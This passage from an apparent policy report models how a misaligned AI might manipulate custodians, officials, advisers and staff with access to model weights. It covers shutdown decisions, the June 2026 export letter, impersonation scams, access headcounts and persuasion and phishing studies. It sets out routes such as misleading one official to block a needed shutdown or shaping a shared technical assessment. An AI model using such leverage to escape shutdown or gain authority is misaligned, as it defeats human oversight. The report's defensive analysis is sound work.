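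The last of these measures is the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorized people to be present. Each must understand the task well enough to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step, which Microsoft's digital escorts often could not do. If each custodian had the 1% chance of yielding from the earlier example, both members of a pair would yield 0.01% of the time, though more often if the same false order reached both.

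Two U.S. programs decide who may start and keep working with nuclear weapons or the material to make them. The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons in the armed forces. The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people with access to weapons or weapons material at its own sites. Both begin with a background investigation and continue for as long as the person holds the job. The Energy Department's version includes yearly reviews by supervisors, medical and psychological assessments, and random drug and alcohol tests. Participants must report concerns about themselves and their colleagues, and a manager who doubts someone's reliability can take them off sensitive work at once, without proof of wrongdoing. The military program removed several thousand people a year from nuclear duties in the 1970s and 1980s, often for drug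 or alcohol abuse.

Such close observation might reveal that an AI is pressuring someone, because colleagues could notice a change in behavior. It is less useful against carelessness that a whole team shares. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody realized the warheads were missing for about 36 hours. Several people had skipped checks that would have revealed the mistake, even though the reliability program had certified them for nuclear work.

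## Officials, advisers and military staff

The checks on nuclear custodians are meant to stop anyone from moving a weapon without a valid order. They give much less protection against a valid order from an official whom an AI has misled. Officials have leverage because their decisions bind people who have never dealt with the AI. An AI that persuaded a minister might change the rules for a whole industry, while persuading an executive would give it influence over only one company.

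In government, the persuasion-led route could run through routine paperwork. Suppose an agency has an AI system draft its advice. Some drafts recommend giving the system more data or dropping a review that slows it down, and an official with the authority to approve these changes does so. Each step would look like ordinary modernization, and would in fact be that if the AI were trustworthy.

### Officials by function

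The table sorts officials by what they can do, and some people belong in more than one row.

| Function | Examples | How they could help a misaligned AI | How they could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Presidents, ministers, legislators | Give it wider authority by order or law | Refuse or withdraw that authority |
| License or regulate | Export-control officials, technical assessors | Approve a dangerous model or lift a restriction | Restrict the model |
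| Order a shutdown | A minister with emergency powers | Leave it running, or shut down a model that defenders need | Shut it down |
| Command force | Commanders, officers who approve targets | Order or approve an attack | Refuse or halt one |
| Choose what deciders read | Advisers, drafters, intelligence analysts | Pass on a misleading case | Pass on a warning |

Officials who can order a shutdown are unusual because an AI could benefit whether or not they order one. In July 2026, House lawmakers proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the US Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their models after a catastrophic incident (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The department's secretary would decide in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according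 to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Since consultation doesn't require agreement, the decision would apparently rest with one person.

Requiring more people to agree would not simply make this power safer. Suppose, as before, that an AI has a 1% chance of misleading each official, independently of the others.

| Who can order the shutdown | Chance the AI prevents a necessary shutdown | Chance the AI provokes a needless one |
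|---|---|---|
| One official | 1% | 1% |
| Three officials, who must all agree | 3.0% | 0.0001% |
| Any one of three officials | 0.0001% | 3.0% |

If all three people must agree to a shutdown, the AI can prevent it by making just one of them hesitate. If any one of them can order it alone, the AI can provoke a needless shutdown just as easily. But a developer can usually turn a model back on, while nobody may be able to recall an AI that has spread to other computers. This favors letting each of several people order a shutdown alone, at least a short one.

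Commanders act through subordinates, who can question or refuse an order. But subordinates often know less than the commander about the reasons for an order, and they may have little time to ask. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* cites reports that the US military already uses systems containing AI to identify and rank targets during live operations. An officer who has to approve these targets without time to examine the evidence is in much the same position as Microsoft's digital escorts.

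### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

A recent American case shows how much one office can do. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a license to give any foreign national access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

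The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a single company. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the letters avoid the public notice and comment that a new rule would normally involve, and that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

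The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights or source code, which makes it hard to argue that the company has exported the technology to them.

In late June, the department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department removed the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models.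 Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions. Sobhan also reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so officials may not always need a formal order to restrict a model.

Very few people had to agree to the June letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Kessler said that this kind of letter does not require their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026). One cabinet secretary may therefore have been enough to take two leading models offline, although the president could presumably have overruled the decision.

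The episode is evidence of officials' leverage, not of manipulation by an AI. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders could not easily judge who was right. Outsiders would have the same difficulty if an AI had deceived officials into issuing such an order.

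### When advisers matter more than deciders

Amazon's security researchers reportedly found the way around the safeguards, and its chief executive reportedly passed their findings to the Treasury secretary. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that this private report from a competitor triggered the shutdown without independent validation. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report about Amazon's chief executive, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments. Kessler said the department does this work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing center.

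The center has roughly 30 staff, according to Rasser. If Kessler's account is right, a few of them may have greatly influenced the decision. That influence came from people who held no public office if the press reports are correct. In either case, the secretary had probably not tested the safeguards personally and had to trust someone else's description of them.

*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) uses the case of Kim Philby to explain why such a position is powerful. Philby spied for the Soviet Union while rising through Britain's foreign intelligence service, and for a time he ran its work against Soviet spies. He could steal secrets and also influence which sources and suspicions British and American officials took seriously. The officials above him had more authority, but many of their judgments about the Soviet Union depended on what his section told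 them.

An adviser's leverage is greatest when several deciders depend on the same advice. Suppose an order needs the agreement of four departments, and an AI has an independent 1% chance of misleading each one. It succeeds once in 100 million attempts (0.01^4). Now suppose all four read the same technical assessment. The AI has a 1% chance of misleading its author, and each department then has an even chance of accepting the misleading version. The chance of success rises to about 0.06%, or one in 1,600:

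0.01 × 0.5^4 = 0.000625

In this example, an AI that had already misled the author would succeed 6.25% of the time, compared with about 0.125% if it had instead misled one department head, because it would still need the other three. The author therefore has about 50 times as much leverage as any one head, despite having no vote.

The official who makes a decision can easily have more leverage than the advisers who inform it. An adviser can't sign the order, and an official who hears from several well-informed people may ignore any one of them. A minister who can act alone and distrusts a briefing has more leverage than the person who wrote it. Advisers and drafters matter most when a decision is technical, time is short and nobody else is supplying the same information.

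Having several advisers helps less if they share a mistaken assumption. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Israeli intelligence had many reports of their preparations. But its analysts gave the reports too little weight because they assumed that Egypt would wait for air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. Graves compares this with an AI that frames the evidence before an analyst sees it. Analysts in several agencies could make the same error if they all used the same model.

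### AI in official drafting

In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, check drafts against professional standards and flag trends for people to examine. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes Ellis as saying that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and Ellis said it had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement and says the coworkers are due to be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

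Drafting is hard to separate from thinking in this work, because whoever writes the first version of a key judgment, the conclusion a busy official is most likely to read, decides what it emphasizes and how confident it sounds. An analyst can correct a draft that contradicts the evidence, but will find it harder to notice that the AI left out a report the analyst never saw. Graves adds that the damage could outlast the system that caused it, because even after a company corrected its model, the agency would still have to work out which judgments the AI had influenced and what officials had done because of them.

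Ellis also said that CIA officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The agency wants to buy from several companies so that none of them can restrict how it uses AI. This might also limit how many judgments one misaligned model could influence.

The American military uses AI on a much larger scale. Its GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users, and the agents they create may work with some of the military's most sensitive unclassified data, according to Apollo Research. Other models run on classified networks. The 1.3 million figure includes people doing routine office work, so it is a poor guide to how many users have influence over an important decision. Comparable figures for ministers, legislators and their staff would be more informative but do not seem to be public. One aide who relies on AI to prepare a minister's briefings could matter more than thousands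 of soldiers who use it for paperwork.

Existing safeguards against insiders may not cover AI systems. Apollo Research notes that most of the American rules define an insider as a person, even though an AI model with access to secret files could leak or sabotage them too. An agency could vet and monitor an analyst more thoroughly than the AI system that writes the analyst's first draft.

### Impersonating officials

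An AI that could convincingly impersonate an official might not need to influence one. In mid-June 2025, someone used an AI-generated voice to pose as US secretary of state Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers*. According to a State Department cable, the aim was probably to gain access to information or accounts.

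The attempts failed, and one official called them "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). Neither the cable nor the officials named a suspect. News had emerged a few weeks earlier of a similar attempt, in which someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, called and messaged elected officials and business executives. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from Wiles' personal phone.

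The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces the impersonation of senior officials back to at least 2023. The impostors have targeted officials' relatives and acquaintances, among others. They have asked about trade and security policy and requested money, personal documents and introductions to people the target knows. Someone with no government job can therefore have leverage because an official trusts them.

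Some later schemes succeeded. In 2026, a victim in Singapore joined a video call that appeared to include the prime minister and other officials, and then transferred at least 4.9 million Singapore dollars to the criminals. The Straits Times' *Victim loses at least $4.9m in scam involving deepfakes of PM Wong* reports that, after paying, the victim contacted the real secretary to the cabinet and discovered the fraud.

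Mexican authorities announced in October 2026 that they had arrested a former state treasurer and four other people accused of imitating Supreme Court justices, governors and presidential staff, sometimes with cloned voices. Investigators said the group had obtained substantial sums since 2021 and had also asked for business contracts and government jobs for associates, according to Arab News' *Mexico busts network that used AI to clone VIP voices*. The victims included politicians and public officials, according to N+'s *Así Operaba Familia Que Extorsionaba Con IA*, and a judge ordered the five suspects held for trial. For an AI seeking access, getting someone a government job would be more useful than getting money, if that person was willing to help the AI.

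People appear to have run all these schemes using AI as a tool, and none is known to have changed a government decision. But the schemes show that protection must also cover the people who receive instructions in an official's name.

### How many people have to agree

Government is arguably harder to manipulate than a company. Major laws usually need many votes, and rival parties have an interest in exposing each other's mistakes. Courts can strike down orders, and departments often resist decisions that reduce their authority. An AI that misled one official would still have to get past people who distrust that official for reasons unrelated to AI.

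Several of these checks operated after the June letter. The press published it on June 16, and one of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23. In July, members of both parties questioned Kessler about the bureau's approach. In August, senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public legal framework for evaluating advanced models and to explain its current policy within 30 days, according to the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026).

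All of this happened after the models had gone offline, and the controls ended after the company and the department negotiated. The delay was expensive but tolerable because the department could reverse its decision. If officials had been misled into approving something permanent, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, a court ruling or a hearing a month later could not have undone it.

Emergencies and secrecy reduce the number of people who have to agree before officials act. Rasser describes a 24-hour scramble before the June letter, leaving little time to test the claims behind it. The letter was also confidential, so people outside the process could not object before it took effect. Rasser proposes a new agency that would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim before ordering temporary measures, and 30 days to publish a written determination. An AI would then have to deceive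 the agency's reviewers as well as the person who raised the alarm.

Governments also give new problems to small groups, which can act faster than large ones. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force," a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its four named members are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

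The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that the announcement did not specify the group's powers. The group will review current law and consider what Congress might do. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says its members have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. Even if they can only advise, their report could determine which options the president and Congress consider first.

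Nothing suggests that anyone has manipulated this group or that its members are especially easy to mislead. They lead different agencies with their own staff, and they plan to consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and infrastructure operators. Both should make it harder for one source to control what they hear. But aides will probably summarize much of this for them, and the aides will probably far outnumber the members.

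## How many people hold such access

The number of people with critical access depends heavily on what counts as access. In November 2025, an outside critic and an Anthropic employee disagreed about whether a definition in the company's safety policy covered thousands of people.

### A dispute over one definition

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures Anthropic adopted in May 2025 to prevent theft of its strongest models' weights. The company committed to being "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. The commitment did not cover "sophisticated insiders", which the paper defines as insiders who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them.

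In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise about corporate spies. Anthropic's model, Claude, runs in many ordinary data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, a team there could reach the machines and, in his view, extract the weights without much difficulty. Habryka put the chance that any of the three would consider this worth trying within a year at about 6%.

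Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that the policy already excluded this threat. He read "insiders" as potentially including people Anthropic did not employ, and a definition published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, seemed to support this. He also thought it natural to group together everyone with authorized access, because such people are hard to defend against and a company has its own reasons to keep their number small.

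Habryka objected that this reading would cover about 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas people who had read the policy expected 50 to 100. The larger estimate is 20 to 60 times the smaller one.

Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner firms had authorized access to the weights, and expected that more people inside Anthropic than outside it met the definition. Habryka answered that authorization did not matter, since a thief would ignore it. The policy referred to access to *systems that process* weights, and a data-center executive can more or less walk up to one. Karnofsky then acknowledged having meant authorized access to the weights, and did not know why the policy was worded differently. Karnofsky still guessed, without confidence, that someone who could only log in to machines that process the weights would find it quite difficult to get the weights out.

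Habryka had the better argument about the wording. The danger is harder to judge because it depends on how well each data center hides the weights from the people who run it. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, said the company's protections extended to its cloud environments but would not discuss particular partners. Nobody in the exchange had counted the people with access. Habryka gave both estimates without explaining how he reached them, and Karnofsky offered no figure.

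When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its policy covered in May 2025, one reason it gave was that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. That is plausible for 50 to 100 employees, but much less so for 2,000 to 3,000 people, most of whom work for other companies.

Habryka asked for a clearer definition of "sophisticated insiders," but Anthropic has since dropped the term. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July mentions it only in a list of past changes. The policy now recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers show that even malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive, could not use that access to contribute much more to a catastrophe. Anthropic describes this as a goal for the whole industry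 and does not commit to meeting it alone.

The July policy gives one number related to access, a requirement that at least 200 employees receive unredacted copies of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Previously all staff with regular clearance received them, but the company decided that some of the information might be too sensitive to share so widely, especially as it grew. These employees have sensitive knowledge, but many of them may have no access to weights.

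### The best figures for each group

Companies disclose their total number of employees much more readily than the number who can reach something dangerous. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which takes the figures from the company's October stock-market filing. The best figure for OpenAI comes from press reports. Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026) relays a March Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that the company had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year.

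Even total headcounts are hard to find for the other groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four outside organizations that began evaluating its models and safeguards from inside the company in November 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The number of people is harder to determine, since one organization might send two people or twenty. Several other entries in the table are also examples from earlier cases, included to give some sense of scale.

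| Role group | Best figure | Date | Who it counts | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 5,300 at Anthropic; about 4,500 at OpenAI | September 2026; March 2026 | All employees | How many can reach weights or change training code; totals for other developers |
| Outside evaluators | No total found; 4 organizations inside OpenAI | November 2026 | Organizations | How many people they send, and what those people can reach |
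| Labeling firms | No total found | – | – | How many labelers there are, and how many write examples |
| Cloud and data-center staff | No total found; 1,900 to 2,950 for Anthropic's partners (disputed estimate) | November 2025 | People who can reach machines that process Anthropic's weights | How many could take a usable copy; figures for other developers |
| Help desks | No total found; 226 on one contractor's Coinbase account | 2025 | Customer-support staff laid off after a breach | How many can reset an administrator's login |
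| Maintainers of critical software | No total found; 1 volunteer for XZ Utils | Until 2022 | The person in charge of one widely used program | How many can publish a release alone |
| Certified grid operators | No total found | – | – | How many now work in a control room, and who else can reach its systems |
| DNA-synthesis providers | No total found; 38 suppliers in one test | October 2023 | Companies | How many employees can release a flagged order |
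| Relevant officials | No total found; about 30 at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 2026 | Staff of one federal testing center | How many can sign a critical order, and who advises them |

The estimate for cloud staff comes from subtracting Habryka's guesses for Anthropic staff from the guesses for everyone who met the broad definition. The low end is 2,000 minus 100, or 1,900, and the high end is 3,000 minus 50, or 2,950. Both are as uncertain as the original guesses, and Karnofsky's remarks imply a much lower figure for people with authorized access.

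The two developers' employees add up to 9,800 (5,300 + 4,500), although the figures are six months apart. If OpenAI had already reached its target of 8,000, the total would be 13,300. This is the only reasonable sum, because the table as a whole mixes employees, companies and a single volunteer.

Roughly 250 to 500 of the 9,800 might be authorized to reach weights, including about 135 to 270 at Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's workforce grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, so it had about 1,960 employees a year earlier (5,300 ÷ 2.7). Habryka's 50 to 100 people would have been 2.5% to 5% of them, and this rough calculation applies the same share to all 9,800.

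This estimate rests on one outsider's guess and assumes that access grew in proportion to the workforce and that OpenAI is organized like Anthropic. Either assumption could be badly wrong. A company can hire salespeople without giving more people access to weights, and OpenAI planned to put many of its new employees into product development and sales as well as research. The estimate is useful mainly as an order of magnitude: hundreds of people at the two companies, rather than tens or thousands.

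Some people in blocking roles, such as security staff, are easier to count. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and closely related jobs. The company then had between 940 and 1,960 employees, which implies about 50 to 100 people in those jobs. If the share has stayed the same, there are now about 275 among its 5,300 employees.

Many of the missing numbers probably exist in private records. American electricity companies, for example, must know which workers the grid-security standard requires them to vet. The services that distribute open-source software presumably know which accounts can publish a new version of each program. If these organizations published totals without names, planners could fill several rows of the table, and an AI looking for a particular person would learn little.

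### Three layers of access

Headcounts are more useful when they group people by how much help each would need to complete a critical step. People in the first layer could complete the step alone, those in the second would need one or two others, and those in the third could only contribute, for example by passing on information or failing to report something odd. Each step has its own grouping, so a person may be in the first layer for one step and the third for another.

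| Layer | Who might belong to it | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Could complete a step alone | A maintainer who can publish software; a help-desk worker who can reset a powerful login; a DNA reviewer who can release a flagged order; an official who can sign an order | No total; usually a few people for each program, supplier or office |
| Would need one or two others | Developers' staff with authorized access to weights, where a second person must approve | 250 to 500 at Anthropic and OpenAI (estimate) |
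| Could only contribute | Most other employees of the developers; most labelers; advisers without a vote | 9,300 to 9,550 at Anthropic and OpenAI (estimate), plus an unknown number elsewhere |

The last row of the table is the 9,800 employees minus the estimated 250 to 500 people with access to weights. It is a generous upper limit for the two companies, because some of those employees probably couldn't contribute anything useful.

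Staff with access to weights are in the second layer because of a rule Anthropic described in 2025. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. If the rule worked perfectly, nobody at Anthropic could copy the weights by themselves, so the first layer would be empty for that step.

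The first layer was probably not quite empty. In the same document, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls as work still to be done, without saying whether any of them applied to the weights. Whoever administers the approval system may also be able to change it. The 250 to 500 figure also assumes that OpenAI requires a second approval for every copy. If it doesn't, some or all of OpenAI's share, about 115 to 230 people, belong in the first layer.

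The table leaves out cloud staff because Habryka and Karnofsky in effect disagreed about which layer these staff belong to. Habryka thought that people with physical access could probably take the weights if an executive helped them avoid supervision. That would add 1,900 to 2,950 people to the second layer, for a total of 2,150 to 3,450. If Karnofsky was right that most of them would find it very hard to get the weights out, they belong in the third layer, bringing it to 11,200 to 12,500 people. The number of people with some access is the same either way, but the group that needs close attention is several times larger if Habryka was right.

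Executive decisions can also require as few as two people. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to release a model. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the assessment also needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company.

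Ownership gives a few people a different kind of control. After Anthropic's shares begin trading, its seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of them will be enough to decide an ordinary question, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Each founder would need three others, so none of them quite fits in the second layer, though four is still a very small number. However, the trust will generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

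For several other groups, the first layer is small in any one place but could be large in total. If each of the 38 DNA suppliers in the 2023 test had one employee who could release a flagged order alone, the group would add 38 people, and if each had five, it would add 190. Those staffing levels are invented, but they show that knowing the number of suppliers still leaves the number of people uncertain by a factor of at least five.

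### What distorts the count

Double counting is probably the most common error that makes a total too high, because one person can appear on several lists. Anthropic had an estimated 50 to 100 security staff in 2025, and Habryka's guess for people with access to weights was also 50 to 100. At the upper end, the two groups together contain 200 people if nobody belongs to both and 100 if they are the same people. Security staff often need unusual access to do their jobs, so some overlap is likely. A cloud company's engineer who also maintains public software would appear in two rows of the first table.

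Rapid hiring makes figures out of date within months. Of Anthropic's 5,300 employees in September 2026, at most about 1,960 had been there a year earlier. A staff list from September 2025 would therefore have omitted at least 63% of the 2026 staff, and more if anyone had left in between.

Turnover also increases the number of people who have had access. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* describes a wave of departures from Google's AI teams in 2026, with some researchers joining Anthropic and OpenAI and others founding companies. If 100 people at a company have access to weights, and 15 of them leave and are replaced during the year, 115 people have had access by the end of the year. If the company has closed the accounts of the 15 who left, they belong in the count only for steps that require knowledge but not a working login.

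Temporary permissions create a similar problem, because counting only current ones would make the group look too small. Anthropic's approvals expire, so few people may have current permission to access the weights at any given time, while many more are entitled to request it. The 2025 definition counted both groups. That was sensible for judging what an AI could achieve, since someone who can get permission by giving a plausible reason has nearly the same leverage as someone who already has it.

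Headcounts of employees usually leave out contractors and their subcontractors. Mint reported in October 2026 that OpenAI tells employees in security training to wipe their whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff have been compromised. Those workers have no accounts on the company's research systems, and many may work for other firms, but OpenAI evidently thinks they could learn something valuable. Few of them could do more than contribute to a critical step. Counting them would make the third layer larger and harder to define, because the same reasoning applies to building managers, couriers and families.

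The computing side also involves many companies. Habryka's estimate concerned three cloud companies, but according to Mint, Anthropic's filing disclosed large contracts with eight companies, mostly for computing: Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, Advanced Micro Devices, Nscale, Lambda and Broadcom. Some supply chips and may never handle a model's weights. Others may rent buildings or hire their own maintenance firms. Anthropic said in 2025 that partners running its models had to apply equivalent security controls, including protection against insiders. This requirement limits what a partner's staff can do, but it doesn't give Anthropic a count of those staff.

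Access is also spread over several countries, each of which keeps its own records. OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). OpenAI's worldwide total presumably includes those people, so adding the two numbers would count them twice. Subtracting one from the other would be imprecise, because the British figure is an average over a year and the worldwide one describes a single moment. Someone who moved from London to California during the year, as some of Google's AI leaders did, could appear in both countries' figures. A government that counted only people working in its own country would miss colleagues abroad who could reach the same files.

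AI agents are the hardest to include in the count. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The number of engineers is therefore a less reliable guide to who is changing the code than it used to be.

Access may not have narrowed even if fewer people hold it, because AI agents may have inherited their permissions. It is also unclear whether a hundred agents with separate accounts count as a hundred holders of access or as one if they all run on the same model. Anthropic's July 2026 policy seems to recognize part of the problem. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for concerning behavior by insiders, including AI systems.

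Overlapping lists make the total too high, but contractors, recent hires, former staff and AI agents are easy to leave out. For the third layer, the omissions are probably much larger than the overlaps, so published headcounts most likely understate it. The first layer is small enough in most organizations to check name by name.

### Which layer to call the perimeter

The full access perimeter includes all three layers. Not every purpose requires all of them, so planners should specify which layers they mean by the term.

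A company deciding where to require a second approval should look at the first layer, the people who could no longer act alone under the new rule. Measures that are expensive per person, such as background investigations or individual support, should cover the first two layers. For access to weights, the estimates above put hundreds of people in those layers at the two largest developers, and perhaps a few thousand if Habryka is right about the cloud companies.

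Low-effort measures can cover all three layers, including warning people that an AI may impersonate a colleague, giving them somewhere to report a strange request, and making it normal to confirm an instruction before acting on it. These measures should also reach people who wouldn't be on any list, such as the maintainer in the July incident.

Estimating risk requires breaking the totals down by layer of access. Multiplying the number of people with any access by a single probability that a person gives in to manipulation would treat a labeler and an administrator as equally useful to an AI. It would also count two people who must act together as two separate chances of success.

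## How the risk grows with the number of people

The risk depends on how many people have critical access, how likely each of them is to yield to manipulation, and whether one cause could make several of them yield together. Nobody has measured how likely people in the roles described so far are to yield. But researchers have measured how often people change an opinion, click a link or accept bad advice after contact with an AI, and their results might be a starting point for an estimate.

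### Opinions, donations and petitions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments that included 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, online volunteers rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted about 15 minutes. The best of the skilled human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation.

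| Persuader | Average shift toward the persuader's side, compared with a neutral chat (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13.9 |

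The AI's advantage seems to come from how much material it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. An approver who receives a long, fluent justification with every request may have the same difficulty.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. So a single conversation probably doesn't create a lasting ally, though an AI that works with someone every day could repeat its argument.

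In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested other actions with 14,779 British adults in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In their second experiment, people who discussed a real petition with an AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who chatted with an AI about something neutral. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized with the cause. The AI models and strategies that changed opinions most were also not the ones that produced the most signatures, so the chance that someone will act can't simply be calculated from how much their opinion changed.

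Someone who signs a petition during a paid survey risks almost nothing, but someone who does something harmful at work could lose their job or go to prison. Colleagues might also see it, and the act may take several steps, with time to reconsider between them. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often people would knowingly help an AI do harm.

The experiments may be a better guide to unwitting help. Approving a change that looks routine is no harder for an honest employee than signing a petition, because the employee sees nothing to refuse. The experiments also gave the AI one short conversation with a stranger, whereas an AI at work might have months and would know a good deal about the person's job.

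Experiments are unlikely to close this gap, because researchers can't ethically induce people to do serious harm. The nine Google DeepMind studies in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used small stakes for this reason. In these studies of 10,101 people in Britain, India and the United States, a model told to manipulate participants could change their beliefs and choices about public policy, finance and health. The results differed between topics and between countries, so even a good study of financial decisions may be a poor guide to manipulation in a data center.

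Some people also choose badly without any manipulation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and Liu, 2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which participants shifted toward harmful financial options 62% of the time after talking to a covertly manipulative AI, compared with 36% after talking to a neutral one. The manipulation therefore accounts for about 26 of the 62 percentage points.

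### Clicks on deceptive emails

Phishing tests come closer to ordinary working life because many measure what employees do with a deceptive message. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 7,741 university employees, run as part of their security training. About 4% clicked on a generic message, 10% on one tailored to them by an AI, and 24% on one tailored by a human researcher. The last figure comes from only 99 delivered emails.

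The university had warned its staff to expect a test, which probably lowered these rates, but it also let the emails past its spam filter. Employees with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on the AI's emails. Czybik and colleagues attribute this largely to weaknesses in the emails that better models might avoid, so prominent people may not be safer from future models.

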